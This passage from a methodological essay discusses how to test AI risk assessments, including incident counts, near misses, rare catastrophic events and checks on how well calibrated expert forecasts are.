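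Any useful risk score can lead a company to add safeguards, so a risk that was correctly scored as high may then cause fewer incidents. But explanations like this can excuse any ranking if they are found afterwards, so a fair test would require the assessor to name the expected exceptions before anyone counts the incidents. The assessor should also record each system's safeguards and compare systems that have similar ones.

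Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because two checks didn't change it. One was a test of four language models, three of which had originally sorted the incidents, and the other was a comparison with 1,200 human-labelled incidents. These checks support their method of sorting incidents, but they can't support the experts' votes, which never depended on the sorting.

Where safeguards work, counting near misses provides more events for testing an assessment. In A, clinicians stop about 90 dangerous orders a year and miss about ten, so counting both lets the hospital test a score of the model's error rate against 100 events a year instead of ten. For public products, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) extracts the amount of harm from incident databases and compares it across periods. It treats the totals as lower bounds, and a rise could still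 reflect more reporting rather than more harm.

### Testing an estimate of D

We can learn almost nothing about an assessment's accuracy by waiting to see whether D happens. The probability of ten years without D is 99.99% if its yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and 99.8% if it is 1 in 5,300. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 5,300 would take about 16,000 years without D under unchanged conditions.

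The earlier steps happen more often. Suppose the developer detects 12 serious attempts to misuse the assistant in three years. The rate is then probably between two and seven a year, instead of between 0.1 and 10. If the errors are independent, the range for D's frequency shrinks from a factor of 54 either way to about 26. But the expected harm rises from 190 people a year to about 280, because four attempts a year is more than the experts' median of one. The developer may also have missed some attempts, so 12 is a minimum.

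The developer could test the experts by having them forecast intermediate events. They would give 90% ranges for quantities that the developer will know within a year, such as the number of attempts or the share of testers who get past the safeguards. If only 80% of the ranges contain the answer, the experts are overconfident, and that degree of overconfidence raised D's expected harm to about 1,100. Reliably distinguishing 80% from 90% takes about 100 forecasts. Experts who do well on these forecasts could still be wrong about whether an attacker with crucial help would harm a million people, because nobody has observed such an event.

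Saeri and colleagues' survey will provide a partial test of this kind by late 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, the expected number that do so is at least 1.8. The researchers didn't estimate the chance that at least one occurs, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Correlation doesn't change the expected number, but it makes five years without a catastrophe more likely, so such a period would be only modest evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.
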